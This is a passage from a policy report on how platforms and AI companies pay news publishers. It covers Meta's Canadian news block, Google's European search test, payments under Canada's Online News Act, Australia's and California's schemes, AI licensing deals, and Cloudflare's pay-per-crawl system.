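Harger values each lost visit at $0.13 and concludes that the average outlet lost $156,000 a year, compared with about $63,000 received from Google under the Act. These averages cover different groups, since the loss is for 100 leading outlets and the payment is for all 1,500 that applied. Together, her 100 outlets would have lost about $15.6 million a year, or $7.5 million counting only visits from Facebook, while Google pays C$100 million a year. News businesses as a whole could therefore have gained from the Act even if Meta's withdrawal caused all the lost visits she counts, although the outlets that lost the most didn't necessarily receive the most money.

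That is little comfort to a publisher that relied on Facebook. Jeff Elgie, who runs the local news company Village Media, said he would tell the government to "keep your damn money and give us the Facebook traffic back".

There is almost no evidence on whether the block changed what journalists wrote. *The News about the News* (Waatainen, 2024), an undergraduate paper, compared newspaper headlines from before and after the block and found no observable effect on how much sensational or foreign news they contained. The comparison doesn't show whether newsrooms produced fewer stories. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), the union Unifor counts 142 local outlets that closed in Canada over five years, but that period began well before the block, and local papers were already closing for other reasons.

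### Canada: what Meta lost

Meta seems to have lost very little. Facebook's user numbers and the time people spent on it stayed steady after the block, according to tracking firms' data reported by Reuters and summarised in Gizmodo's *Facebook Userbase Is Apparently Unbothered by Canadian News Ban*.

Parker and colleagues studied 589 public Facebook groups devoted to politics or local communities. All of them had often shared Canadian news, so if losing news reduced activity anywhere on Facebook, it should have done so there. The groups had as many posts after the block as before, and each post got as many reactions. In a smaller sample of 60 groups, the number of people posting didn't change either. In the political groups, links to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8% to 1.4% of all links.

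Part of the reason is that news didn't disappear entirely. People posted screenshots of articles, altered web addresses so that Facebook wouldn't recognise them, or linked to an outlet's post on X. The number of screenshots in political groups tripled in the four months after the block. There were still fewer screenshots than there had been links, but they drew about as much engagement in total, so Facebook kept the discussion without sending readers to the publishers.

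In the Observatory's July 2024 survey, only 22% of Canadians knew about the block, and 70% of Facebook users still said they used the site for news. By the 2026 survey, 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users knew about it. Among those who knew, 45% said they visited news sites directly and 36% said they used a news app, but about a quarter had changed nothing or disengaged from news.

Holder and colleagues' estimate assumes that Facebook would lose all the advertising revenue associated with news if the news were gone. These results are strong evidence against that assumption. Canadians apparently spent the time on other posts instead. Publishers lost more than Meta did, and local publishers lost the most.

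### The talks about bringing news back

In early November 2026, Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told Politico that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year. She said trade talks between Canada and the United States would "very likely" settle the matter (Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*).

Later that month Politico reported that the two sides had been close to an agreement in August, before the trade talks collapsed. CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) lists the terms given by one unnamed official. Meta would stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers, and pay for two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes Google's money. In return the government would exempt Meta from the Online News Act. The culture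 minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss the talks. Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' association News Media Canada, doubts the report because so few people on the Canadian side know what is happening.

If the report is right, Meta would carry news links without paying for them, and publishers would accept this because they want the readers. Bargaining theory predicts this outcome for a platform that loses little without news. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, by the media policy blogger howardalaw (2026), adds that the commercial deals would cover the use of news in Meta's AI products, and that Meta would pick which outlets to pay.

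Two salaries and a few AI licences would probably not meet the Act's conditions for an exemption, so the government might have to change the law or interpret it very generously. An exemption on these terms would give Google a strong argument for paying less when its own exemption ends in 2029. Unifor wrote to Miller on 2 December asking him to reject any deal unless Meta provides fair compensation, and said that a deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards.

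Publishers also have leverage because Meta could be brought back under the Act. The broadcasting regulator has yet to rule on a legal challenge over Meta letting some smaller outlets post stories from the Canadian Press, the national news agency. The Observatory says the screenshots should arguably bring Meta back under the Act too. If the regulator agreed with either argument, Meta could no longer avoid bargaining by blocking most news.

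### Google's test on European users

Google has also measured what it would lose without news. For about two and a half months from November 2024, it hid EU-based news publishers' results from 1% of its users in eight EU countries. In March 2025, it reported that these people had used Google 0.8% less and that the effect on its advertising revenue was too small to measure, because the lost searches had earned little or nothing.

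This design measures what a platform loses better than any of the Canadian studies, because it allows a comparison with similar people who were using ordinary Google at the same time. The result is also far from Holder and colleagues' estimate that 35% of Google's American search advertising is attributable to news. If that share depended on European publishers in the same way, the test would have shown a very large fall in revenue. The simplest explanation is that people searching for election news aren't about to buy anything, so advertisers pay little to reach them.

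Publishers objected to the test from the start. French magazine publishers went to court, and a Paris judge barred Google from including France, with a penalty of €900,000 for each day it disobeyed. Publishers elsewhere complained that Google had designed the test, run it and reported on it without an outside check.

The test also leaves out some of what a full withdrawal would cost. The affected users could still find British and American news outlets, Wikipedia and government sites. They had little time to notice that European newspapers were missing, and no competitor was advertising a search engine that still had them. A loss too small to measure could also still be a lot of money. A 0.5% fall in the $57 billion that Google earns from American search advertising, for example, would be $285 million.

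So the test supports a low but nonzero price for links to news. Only the platform can run this kind of experiment, so a publisher or arbitrator who wants to know what news is worth to Google has to either trust Google's figures or find a way to make Google run the test under supervision.

### What an AI company would lose by dropping news

An AI company facing a charge for fetching news could stop fetching it. It would give up less than Facebook did, because its models would keep what they learned in training and lack only newer facts, such as the result of last night's council vote.

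A chatbot could often get those facts from another outlet's rewrite or the council's own website, much as Canadians used screenshots to get around Meta's block. Users might not notice the gap, because a chatbot's answer can look complete whichever sources are missing. Most Canadians didn't realise that news had gone from Facebook, even though they could have seen there that a newspaper's page was empty.

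Publishers would lose less too. Those in Spain and Canada suffered because Google News and Facebook had been sending them readers. Chatbots send few, so a publisher that a chatbot dropped would mostly lose its licence fee, if it had one. Some people who got a poor answer from the chatbot might visit the publisher's site instead. Zhao and Berman's finding that large publishers lost about 7% of their visits after blocking AI crawlers is evidence against this, but the estimate is shaky.

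Google is the exception, because it runs both a search engine and AI products. A publisher might welcome being removed from AI Overviews but still need to appear in the search results below them. If Google can respond to a charge on AI answers by removing the publisher from both, its threat is as strong as it was in Germany. France's competition authority dealt with a similar problem by ordering Google to keep showing articles while it negotiated, and a law on AI payments would need a similar rule.

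Because AI companies compete with each other, one that withdrew news could lose more business than Meta did. If one chatbot doesn't have today's news, a user can ask another, whereas a Facebook user can't easily move their friends and groups to a different site. Google's European test couldn't measure this kind of switching, and a test on 1% of a chatbot's users would also miss most of it.

But the German case shows how publishers might undo that advantage. If each publisher can waive payment, many will waive it for the company that sends them the most readers and ask the others to pay. With AI, that company would most likely be Google, and the smaller developers would have to pay for news or do without it.

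## Payment records and newsroom data: whether the money produced more journalism

Canada publishes which news businesses receive Google's money and how much each gets, while Australia's deals are private contracts. Platform money is therefore easier to trace into newsrooms in Canada, although payments there began only in March 2025.

### Who got Google's money in Canada

In October 2026 the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, published an independent auditor's report on the first C$100 million that Google paid for its exemption from the Online News Act. *Audit Reveals $60M in Google News Funds Paid Before Checks Were Done* (Quintet, 2026) reports that the Canadian Journalism Collective had paid C$96.7 million to 445 news businesses by the end of June. Publishers received C$60.7 million, private broadcasters C$29.2 million and CBC/Radio-Canada C$6.86 million.

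To divide the money, the collective counts the hours that each business's employees spent producing original news meant to appear online. It then pays every publisher the same hourly rate and every private broadcaster a lower one. In April 2026, the collective's director, Sarah Spring, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that the first-year rates were C$7.89 for publishers and C$3.55 for broadcasters (*Evidence*, 2026). A journalist who works 40 hours a week all year therefore brings in about C$16,400 for a newspaper but C$7,400 for a radio station.

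Private broadcasters received less per hour than publishers because their share of the money is capped at 30%. Dividing the totals by the hourly rates suggests that broadcasters had slightly more eligible hours than publishers (8.2 million against 7.7 million) but shared half as much money.

The average payment was about C$217,000, but few recipients get close to that. Postmedia, Bell Media, the CBC, Corus and the Globe and Mail together received about C$29 million of the first year's money, based on amounts in *Postmedia Piggies Are Hogging The Funding Trough* (Mastracci, 2026) and *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* (Legree, 2026). Without these five companies, the average falls to about C$153,000, which is still far more than a typical recipient gets. Spring says most recipients are local outlets with only a couple of employees. A weekly paper with two full-time journalists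 would get about C$33,000.

The average also counts Postmedia, which owns newspapers across the country, as one recipient. It can't be compared with Harger's figure of about $63,000 per outlet, because she divided the money among 1,500 applicants. More than 1,400 news businesses answered Google's first call, but only about 600 then applied to the collective, according to the CRTC's *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025* (2025).

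Payments based on journalists' past hours go to whichever company employs them. The first year's payments depended on hours worked in 2023, so a company that had cut its newsroom since then still received money for the people who had left. Postmedia's payment rose from C$6.6 million in the first year to C$10.2 million in the second, while the total available grew by only 2.5%. That rise doesn't show that Postmedia added reporters, because a chain's payment can also grow when it buys another publisher and takes over its journalists, which doesn't increase the amount of journalism in Canada.

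### Paid first, checked later

The collective sent out about 60% of the first year's money before it had checked the hours that newsrooms claimed. Board member Gabriel van Loon told Legree that it had checked that each applicant was an eligible news business, and that it paid early because many newsrooms needed the money quickly. It held back the other 40% until an outside accounting firm had reviewed the paperwork.

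The accountants found that some businesses had claimed for freelancers, who don't count, or had overstated their staff. Others never sent the documents, or no longer had enough employees to qualify. The collective deducted the overpayments from later instalments or asked for the money back. Van Loon says the amount it has failed to recover is less than 0.1% of the first year's payments, which is under C$100,000. That figure doesn't show how much the collective overpaid in total, which the auditor kept confidential.

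So the early payments probably cost very little, but they show that newsrooms' own staff numbers need checking before anyone uses them to measure whether payment creates jobs. The collective verified every application before deciding on payments in 2026, when the number of recipients fell slightly to 425.

### What Canadian newsrooms did with it

The collective surveyed recipients in the autumn of 2025, only a few months after the first payments. Most of those who answered said the money had helped them maintain their operations but not yet expand them. This could still be a success, since a job that would otherwise have disappeared produces as much reporting as a new one. But the survey can't show how many jobs would have disappeared without the money, and newsrooms have a reason to tell the organisation paying them that the money is vital.

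Spring read the committee some individual replies. One weekly paper had raised wages and kept a key employee after years of turnover. An Indigenous radio station had hired a part-time journalist. Another newspaper business had started print papers in four new regions since 2024, "thanks in part" to the collective. These are the clearest reports of additional work, though Spring chose them as success stories.

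Interviews in the Reuters Institute's *How Google's funding for Canadian news publishers is split* (2025) gave similar results. The Logic, a business news site with 26 staff, received C$170,000 and said it would use the money for general support and hiring. The Tyee, an online magazine in British Columbia with about 25 staff, had received C$128,000 by then and planned to spend it on rising costs and a few new projects. The Reuters Institute gets some of its funding from Google.

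Some small newsrooms got nothing. IndigiNews, an Indigenous news site, had recently separated from its parent company, and the money for its past work went to the parent. Its publisher, Eden Fineday, thinks the site missed out on about C$55,000, slightly more than a month's budget. IndigiNews spends C$16,000 to C$20,000 a year on advertisements so that Facebook and Instagram users can see its stories despite Meta's ban.

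The Rover, a news site in Montreal, relied on freelancers and didn't have the two full-time employees it needed to qualify. Its two owners incorporated the business and put themselves on the payroll at minimum wage. This added two jobs to the official count, although the owners were already doing the work.

*From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) says the auditor also reported that some recipients had earned more before news disappeared from social media. Geist is a law professor who has long criticised the Act. The complaint is plausible for outlets that relied on Facebook, but no revenue figures are given, and Facebook's value to publishers was already falling. The Tyee once got about 20% of its visits from Facebook, but its publisher says this traffic began to shrink in 2022 and had almost gone just before Meta's ban.

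Other losses can also exceed the payments. Robert Ranger, who runs the Quebec broadcaster RNC Media, called Google's payment "a breath of fresh air" but said it didn't cover the revenue his stations had lost from their television networks.

### Postmedia and its owners

Large companies can also spend the money outside the newsroom. In an open letter quoted by Mastracci, the union CWA Canada says an American hedge fund, Chatham Asset Management, owns about 63% of Postmedia. The union says Postmedia sends tens of millions of dollars a year to its American owners, and wants the company to spend every dollar of subsidy on news.

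Suppose a chain with a newsroom budget of C$100 million receives C$10 million from Google. It could put all C$10 million into the newsroom and cut its own contribution to C$90 million. The accounts would show Google's money going to reporters, even though the newsroom was no bigger and the owners had C$10 million more. A rule about how a publisher spends the payment can't prevent this, but a requirement that the whole newsroom not shrink, like the one attached to Australia's new levy fund, might.

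### Australia's secret contracts

The usual estimate for Google's and Meta's Australian deals under the 2021 code is A$200 million to A$250 million a year, or about A$1 billion in total. The contracts are confidential, so nobody outside the industry can add them up. The best-known source for the yearly amount is Rod Sims, who put it at more than A$200 million. He led Australia's competition regulator when it designed the code and knew many of the people involved. Listed companies such as Nine also give investors some information about this income.

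The A$1 billion total is the yearly estimate added up over four or five years, so it isn't separate evidence. It is also rough, because Meta's payments ended as its contracts ran out from 2024. The estimate is believable, but unlike the Canadian payments, it can't be broken down by newsroom.

This secrecy makes it hard to say who benefited. Google signed with most eligible publishers, while Meta signed with fewer and turned down the public broadcaster SBS and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. Neither outlet is obscure, so Meta's refusals suggest that public-interest journalism was not enough to get a deal.

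### Job advertisements

The most quoted evidence on Australian jobs is from the Australia Institute, a think tank. In *Effect of news media bargaining code on journalism employment*, Browne and Grudnoff counted advertisements for journalists on SEEK, one of Australia's largest job sites. They found 46% more advertisements while the code was in place than on average before the pandemic. They call this a proxy, because the big media companies hadn't supplied the data needed to count the extra journalists directly.

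Job advertisements are a poor measure of how many journalists are employed. If 100 reporters leave for better-paid work and their papers advertise for replacements, there are 100 more advertisements but no more journalists. Turnover like this could have raised the number of advertisements in 2021 and 2022, when workers in many industries were changing jobs.

Employers of all kinds were also advertising more as Australia came out of the pandemic, and the study would need to adjust for that general rise. If advertisements for all jobs had gone up by 40%, for example, the code could account for only about 4% (1.46 ÷ 1.40) of growth out of the 46% rise for journalists. Comparing journalism with similar occupations, such as public relations, would be a much better test.

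The figure is consistent with a large effect on hiring or none at all. Better evidence comes from the ABC, Australia's main public broadcaster, which publicly promised to spend its income from the deals on regional reporting and created more than 50 jobs there. But the ABC's example is weak evidence about commercial companies, whose owners may have other uses for the money.

### Job cuts

If platform money was paying for journalists, some would likely have lost their jobs when it stopped. In June 2024, almost four months after Meta said it would not renew its deals, Nine announced up to 200 job cuts, around 90 of them in publishing. The company blamed the loss of Meta's money and a weak advertising market.

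This is some evidence that the payments supported staff. But the advertising slump would have led to cuts anyway, and a company has an interest in blaming Meta while asking the government to make Meta pay. Separating the two causes would require comparing it with publishers that faced the same slump but never had a Meta deal.

In July 2026 the Australian government gave A$74.6 million to 185 publishers through its Journalism Assistance Fund, at A$39,000 for each full-time journalist over three financial years, according to AdNews' *Nine pockets $16 million of government journalism grant* (2026). Nine received just over A$16 million, a day after it announced 30 redundancies in its newspaper business.

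The job cuts don't show that the grant failed, though the timing looks terrible. A$39,000 over three years is A$13,000 a year, a small part of the cost of employing a journalist. Without the grant, Nine might have cut more jobs or the same 30, and the staff numbers are consistent with both.

### Sims and his critics

Sims defends the code as a competition measure. He argues that publishers needed Google and Facebook far more than the platforms needed any one publisher, so publishers couldn't get a fair price until the code created a threat of arbitration. On this view, the payments are ordinary business income, and publishers shouldn't be required to spend them on more journalism.

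Critics object that publishers don't have to disclose what they received or spend it on news, even though politicians promoted the code as a way to save journalism. They also object that the largest companies got most of the money. Sims can answer that large companies employ most of the journalists, so any scheme that paid by newsroom size, including Canada's, would also give them most of the money.

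The defence is sound if the aim is fairness between companies. But a publisher can receive a fair price and give it all to shareholders, so a fair price doesn't guarantee more reporting. The bargaining model also gives reason to doubt that the price was fair, because the deals depended on the threat of designation as well as on what news was worth to the platforms.

### California: what Google and the state promised, and what arrived

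In August 2024, California's leaders dropped two bills that would have made large technology companies pay for news, in return for a voluntary agreement with Google. One bill would have charged platforms a fee to fund tax credits for journalists' jobs. Legislative staff estimated it would have raised $500 million a year (Stocktonia, 2025).

ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news* reported a total of $250 million for the California agreement, but only half of that was for a new fund for newsrooms. Of Google's $30 million for the first year, $15 million was for the fund, $5 million for an AI "accelerator" and $10 million for existing journalism grants, according to KQED.

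Google agreed to pay into the fund only as a match for state money. Steve Glazer, the former senator who wrote the fee bill, told Stocktonia that the company didn't want to set a precedent that other states could easily copy. When California ran short of money in 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom cut the state's first-year share from $30 million to $10 million, and Google cut its own from $15 million to $10 million. By then, Google had paid nothing into the fund, and Berkeley's journalism school, which was supposed to run it, had pulled out, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Google reduces funding for local news outlets*.

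| California's newsroom fund | Agreed in August 2024 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, first year | $15 million | Cut to $10 million |
| State, first year | $30 million | Cut to $10 million |
| First-year total | $45 million | $20 million pledged, $18.75 million awarded |
| Later years | $20 million a year for four years | $20 million from the state to cover two more years, plus matching money from Google |

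The first awards came on 23 November 2026, more than two years after the agreement. They go to 214 news organisations, over 60% of which have fewer than ten staff, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026). The average award is about $88,000, which is less misleading than Canada's average because no organisation can get more than $250,000. The grant agreements were not yet final.

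These grants reach small newsrooms better than Canada's formula does. But they are one-off payments, so a newsroom that hires a reporter with $88,000 has to find the next year's salary elsewhere. They are also far smaller than the fee proposed in the bill that the agreement replaced. That fee would have raised $500 million a year, which would have covered the entire first round of grants in two weeks.

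California has since gone back to the idea of a tax credit for journalists' jobs, without the fee on platforms. Newsom signed the Community NEWS Act on 30 September 2026. According to *California invests in local news* (Peck, 2026), the credits start with the 2027 tax year and should bring local newsrooms more than $200 million over five years. Taxpayers will pay for them, at around $40 million a year. Newsom has asked for changes so that the credits don't subsidise hedge funds, a worry Canadians also have about Postmedia.

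### Canada turns to public money

Canada's federal budget of November 2026 relies on taxpayers even more heavily. Since 2019, a tax credit has paid Canadian news employers part of each journalist's salary, even if they owe no tax. The rate is 35%, up to C$29,750 per journalist, and was due to fall to 25% at the end of 2026. *A government that 'gets it'* (Scire, 2026) reports that the budget keeps the rate at 35% through 2028 and extends the credit to radio and television newsrooms, at a cost of C$501 million over five years. That averages about C$100 million a year, roughly the same as Google's payment.

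The budget also makes permanent the Local Journalism Initiative, which pays for reporters in places with little coverage. The initiative would get C$134 million over four years and then C$41 million a year. The CBC would get another C$300 million over two years. A separate C$600 million package for film, television and music includes C$91.5 million for broadcasters' news funds, according to *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* (Geist, 2026). Parliament still has to pass the budget, but the governing party has a majority.

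Geist sees this as the end of Canada's attempt to make technology companies pay. That is a slight exaggeration for news, because Google is still paying and its exemption runs until 2029. But almost all the growth in support now comes from the public.

The wage credit is a stronger incentive to hire than Google's payment. If a newspaper hires a reporter at C$60,000 a year, the credit covers C$21,000 and Google's money would later add C$16,400 at the first-year rate, so the paper would pay the remaining C$22,600. Google's fund, like Australia's, has a fixed size, so its hourly rate would fall if every newsroom hired more people, while the credit would still cover 35% of the salary.

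Paul Deegan of the publishers' association News Media Canada told Scire that the two measures are worth about C$47,000 per journalist. That is the maximum, which applies only to journalists earning at least C$85,000, and many local reporters earn much less.

The credit's weakness is that it also pays for journalists whom publishers would employ anyway. In 2024 it cost about C$71 million for just over 3,000 journalists, according to Geist (2026), or roughly C$24,000 each. If only 300 of those jobs depended on the credit, the public paid about C$237,000 for each of them, compared with C$47,000 if 1,500 did. Nobody knows how many did. Deegan calls the credit the main reason that newsrooms have kept or added staff, but his members receive it.

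The Local Journalism Initiative is easier to assess because it pays for specific reporters. It funds all three reporters at IndigiNews, which relies on donations and grants for the rest of its income and would probably not have them otherwise. The wage credit and Google's payment both require at least two journalists on staff, which excludes some of the smallest newsrooms, where an extra reporter would make the most difference.

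### What a convincing study would need

A good study would compare newsrooms that received money with similar ones that didn't, before and after the payments began. If the paid newsrooms went from an average of 5.0 journalists to 4.9 while the unpaid ones went from 5.0 to 4.5, the payments would have saved 0.4 jobs per newsroom, even though staff numbers fell in both groups. A study of only the paid newsrooms would miss this effect.

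Canada has some of the data needed to tell whether the money produced more journalism. The collective has checked its recipients' hours for 2023, before any money arrived, and can check them again each year. But there is no good comparison group. About 150 applicants didn't receive money, but many of them presumably differ from the recipients in ways that affect hiring, such as relying on freelancers. Newsrooms just above and just below the two-employee minimum are more alike, but some, like The Rover, change their paperwork to meet it.

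The lower rate for broadcasters allows another comparison. If the money creates jobs, newspapers should have done better than radio and television stations since 2025, relative to their earlier trends. But broadcasters have had their own crisis in those years, with advertising falling and stations closing, so a gap might not be due to the money.

Any effect on staffing will be hard to detect because the payments are small. If a journalist costs C$80,000 a year to employ, a payment of C$16,400 per journalist covers about a fifth of that. A newspaper could therefore increase its staff by about 20% if it spent all the money on hiring, or by 5% if it spent a quarter. Ordinary turnover can change staffing by more than this, since one resignation halves a newsroom of two, so a study would need hundreds of newsrooms and several years of data.

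A study of whether the money produced more journalism would also have to check where the new hires came from. Cindy Simard, who runs the news operation at three small television stations in eastern Quebec and New Brunswick, told the parliamentary committee that the CBC's French-language service had added 29 journalists in the past year, some of them in places that already had local news. She said the CBC can pay double what she does, and that 111 journalists have passed through two of her stations in ten years. If the CBC hires one of her reporters and she can't find a replacement, a study of the CBC alone would count an added job even though the total number of journalists hadn't changed.

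Staff numbers are only a partial measure, since the aim is more original reporting. The researchers would need to count stories that no other outlet had, or council meetings that a reporter attended. They would also need to know about each newsroom's freelancers, other subsidies, and payments to owners and lenders. The collective asked for little of this in the first year. It asked for the number of hours, the language of the news, and whether the applicant was a broadcaster or an Indigenous outlet. In its 2025 report, the CRTC gave the limited data as one reason it was too early to judge the Act's effects, and said the collective would ask for more in later years.

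California could run the best test. Its next round of applications opens in the summer of 2027, and if there are more good applications than it can fund, the administrators could draw lots among those they rate about equally. The winners and losers would then differ only by chance, like the people with and without AI summaries in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Comparing the number of reporters and original stories in the two groups a year or two later would show whether the grants had produced more journalism.

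## Contracts: what AI companies pay for human writing, and on what terms

AI companies mostly pay through private contracts, as Google and Meta did in Australia. The two sides rarely confirm the price, so the evidence comes from company accounts, court papers and press reports.

AI companies pay for four main things. Archives provide years of past work for training. Live access provides new text for retrieval as it is published. Display rights let a chatbot show summaries or excerpts, often with links. A release ends legal claims over past copying. Many contracts combine several of these for one sum, which makes it hard to tell what the AI company would have paid for each.

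### Archives: News Corp and OpenAI

OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announced a deal giving OpenAI access to current and archived articles from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the Times of London, The Australian and other titles. The deal allows OpenAI to display this material in answers and use it "to enhance its products", a phrase broad enough to cover training.

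Neither OpenAI nor News Corp has published the price of their deal. The usually cited figure of $250 million over five years comes from a report at the time in the Wall Street Journal, a News Corp paper. The Journal said this included credits for using OpenAI's technology as well as cash. Credits may save a publisher money on software, but it can't use them to pay reporters. The deal isn't fully exclusive. News Corp (2026) says in its annual results that it also has an agreement with Meta and is in advanced talks with several other companies.

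At $50 million a year, the OpenAI deal would be worth about 0.6% of News Corp's $9.03 billion revenue, or 1% of the revenue of the two divisions that publish its newspapers. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of AI licensing deals, argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that profit is the better comparison because licensing existing articles costs almost nothing. The deal would be about 6% of the $802 million those two divisions earned before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. But News Corp also spent $643 million buying back its own shares that year, so it already had cash it could have spent on hiring reporters.

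The OpenAI deal doesn't cover books from HarperCollins, which News Corp also owns. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a separate AI training deal. An AI company would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year license, and the author and HarperCollins would each get half.

That is a lot for such a small share of the training data. In its brief in a lawsuit brought by authors, OpenAI (2026) says its models train on hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). If a developer divided $1 billion equally among 10 trillion tokens, a typical book of perhaps 130,000 tokens would earn $13. OpenAI argues that negotiating a licence for any single work would cost far more than the work adds to the model.

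Authors reply that good books are worth more than average web text. Their brief in the same case, published by the Authors Guild (2026), quotes Anthropic as wanting "writing that an editor would approve of". OpenAI's point about negotiating costs is a stronger argument against thousands of separate contracts than against paying for books at all, since one licence could cover many books.

### Live access: Reddit and Google

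Google's deal with Reddit gives Google a direct feed of posts, so it doesn't have to crawl the site page by page. Google can use the posts for training and in its products. In February 2024, Reuters put the price at about $60 million a year.

Reddit's stock-market prospectus from the same month supports a figure of that size, though it didn't give Google's payment separately. Reddit reported data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million of revenue from them in 2024. That was about 8% of its 2023 revenue, a much larger share than News Corp gets from OpenAI. Reddit could sell the same material again, and it signed a deal with OpenAI three months later.

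### Display: the New York Times and Amazon

The New York Times has licensed its work to Amazon since May 2025. Amazon can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its models on Times articles, according to Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. The companies haven't disclosed the price, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year.

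The fee is roughly 1% of the nearly $2 billion a year the Times spends on its journalism. It also has to make up for any lost visits, since someone who hears the news from Alexa has little reason to open the article.

The New York Times Company (2026) reported $4.2 million of generative AI litigation costs in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, its lawsuits against other AI companies would cost about $17 million a year, most of what Amazon reportedly pays it annually. Unlike the Times, a local paper couldn't afford this.

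A licence may also lead a chatbot to cite a publisher more often. In June 2026, news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations each, compared with 6.9 for other publishers' pages (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*). The companies Press Ranger and OtterlyAI produced the figures from 129.3 million citations on seven AI platforms.

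OpenAI tends to sign large publishers, whose articles ChatGPT might cite often even without a deal. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no comparable advantage on those platforms, which is some evidence that publisher size isn't the whole explanation. Comparing each publisher's citations before and after it signed would be a better test. Even a real increase in citations might bring few readers, because people rarely click on the sources an AI answer cites.

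### Release: Anthropic and the authors

Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate websites, for $1.5 billion. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The authors' brief against OpenAI quotes his view that such downloading is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately uses the copies for a lawful purpose.

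Anthropic's settlement covers about 480,000 books and pays a little over $3,000 per book before legal fees. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is deliberate. Anthropic therefore faced possible damages of $360 million to $72 billion, and settled for about four times the minimum.

The $3,000 is a poor guide to what a book is worth for training. Under the judge's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought a second-hand copy for a few dollars, scanned it and trained on it without paying the author. The settlement also gives Anthropic no right to use the books in future and leaves authors free to sue over its models' output.

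| Deal | What the buyer may do | Price | Length | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | Display current and archived articles, and use them to improve products | Reported $250 million in total, including credits | Reported five years | No, Meta also has a deal |
| Reddit and Google | Receive a live feed of posts for training and products | Reported $60 million a year | Two to three years for Reddit's early contracts | No, OpenAI also has a deal |
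| New York Times and Amazon | Display summaries and short excerpts, and train models | Reported $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years | Not disclosed |
| Authors and Anthropic | Nothing new, as the deal only settles past claims | $1.5 billion in total | Past conduct only | Does not apply |

### Which early deals have lasted

Future, the British publisher of PC Gamer and TechRadar, first signed with OpenAI in 2024. On 3 December 2026 Future (2026) announced that it had renewed the deal and would keep supplying articles to ChatGPT. Kerr (2026) reports in *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership* that all Future's staff will get the business version of ChatGPT. The companies didn't say how much cash is involved, or whether the software is part of the payment.

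Future is cutting jobs at the same time, and it reported an annual loss of £202.2 million. Even a fee as large as News Corp's would have covered only about a fifth of that. The renewal shows that both companies still see some value in the arrangement, but it is little evidence that writers' jobs are safe.

Some publishers sue AI companies before signing deals with them. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal in June 2026, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). News Corp calls its approach "woo and sue". By October, OpenAI had around 20 deals with publishers and faced a similar number of lawsuits.

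Lapsed deals are harder to count, since companies have little reason to announce that a deal has ended. Reddit's early contracts should be informative because the company reports licensing income to investors. Those contracts were due to expire in early 2026 or early 2027, depending on their length.

### From lump sums to payment for use

Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in about 40% to 50%. The change is real but probably smaller than those figures make it look, because a contract can include training without emphasizing it. His list of 99 deals is also broad. It includes a $100 million arrangement between the Times and Google, whereas Tobitt counts the Amazon deal as the Times's only AI licence.

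Some newer schemes pay according to use. ProRata, which makes an AI search tool for publishers' websites, promises to share half its advertising revenue with the publishers whose work contributes to each answer. It had signed more than 200 partners, with almost 1,500 publications between them, when the Reuters Institute interviewed its chief business officer. Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers hadn't been paid yet.

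Other deals are meant to turn AI answers into sales. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote. Kelly expects the Times to settle with OpenAI on similar terms, with the chatbot selling the paper's subscriptions, games and recipes. This could work well for the Times, but a paper that mostly covers council meetings has much less to sell.

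Payment for use rewards new work, but it is less predictable than a lump sum, which makes it harder to hire permanent staff. The largest publicly known payments are still fixed sums.

### How a crawler pays for a page

Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system works like this:

1. The crawler identifies itself by signing its request with a cryptographic key that its owner has registered. Any crawler can claim to be Google's, so a name alone isn't enough.
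2. Cloudflare checks the publisher's instructions for that crawler, which are to let it in for free, charge it or block it.
3. If the publisher charges and the crawler hasn't offered to pay, Cloudflare withholds the page. It sends back the web's standard code for "payment required", 402, along with the price.
4. The crawler can leave, or repeat the request and accept the price. To save time, it can state the most it will pay in its first request.
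5. Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's owner and passes the money to the publisher.

When Cloudflare introduced the system in July 2025, each publisher set one price for its whole site, so crawling a six-month investigation cost the same as crawling a football score.

The charge also covers only one fetch, so if an AI company stores the page and uses it in 10,000 answers, the publisher may still get only one payment. The RSL standard, a format that the group Really Simple Licensing created for posting licence terms on a website, lets a publisher ask for payment each time an AI system uses its work in an answer. The publisher can't count those answers itself, so it depends on the AI company to report them. RSL also doesn't enforce the terms, so a publisher needs something like Cloudflare's system to block crawlers whose operators don't accept them.

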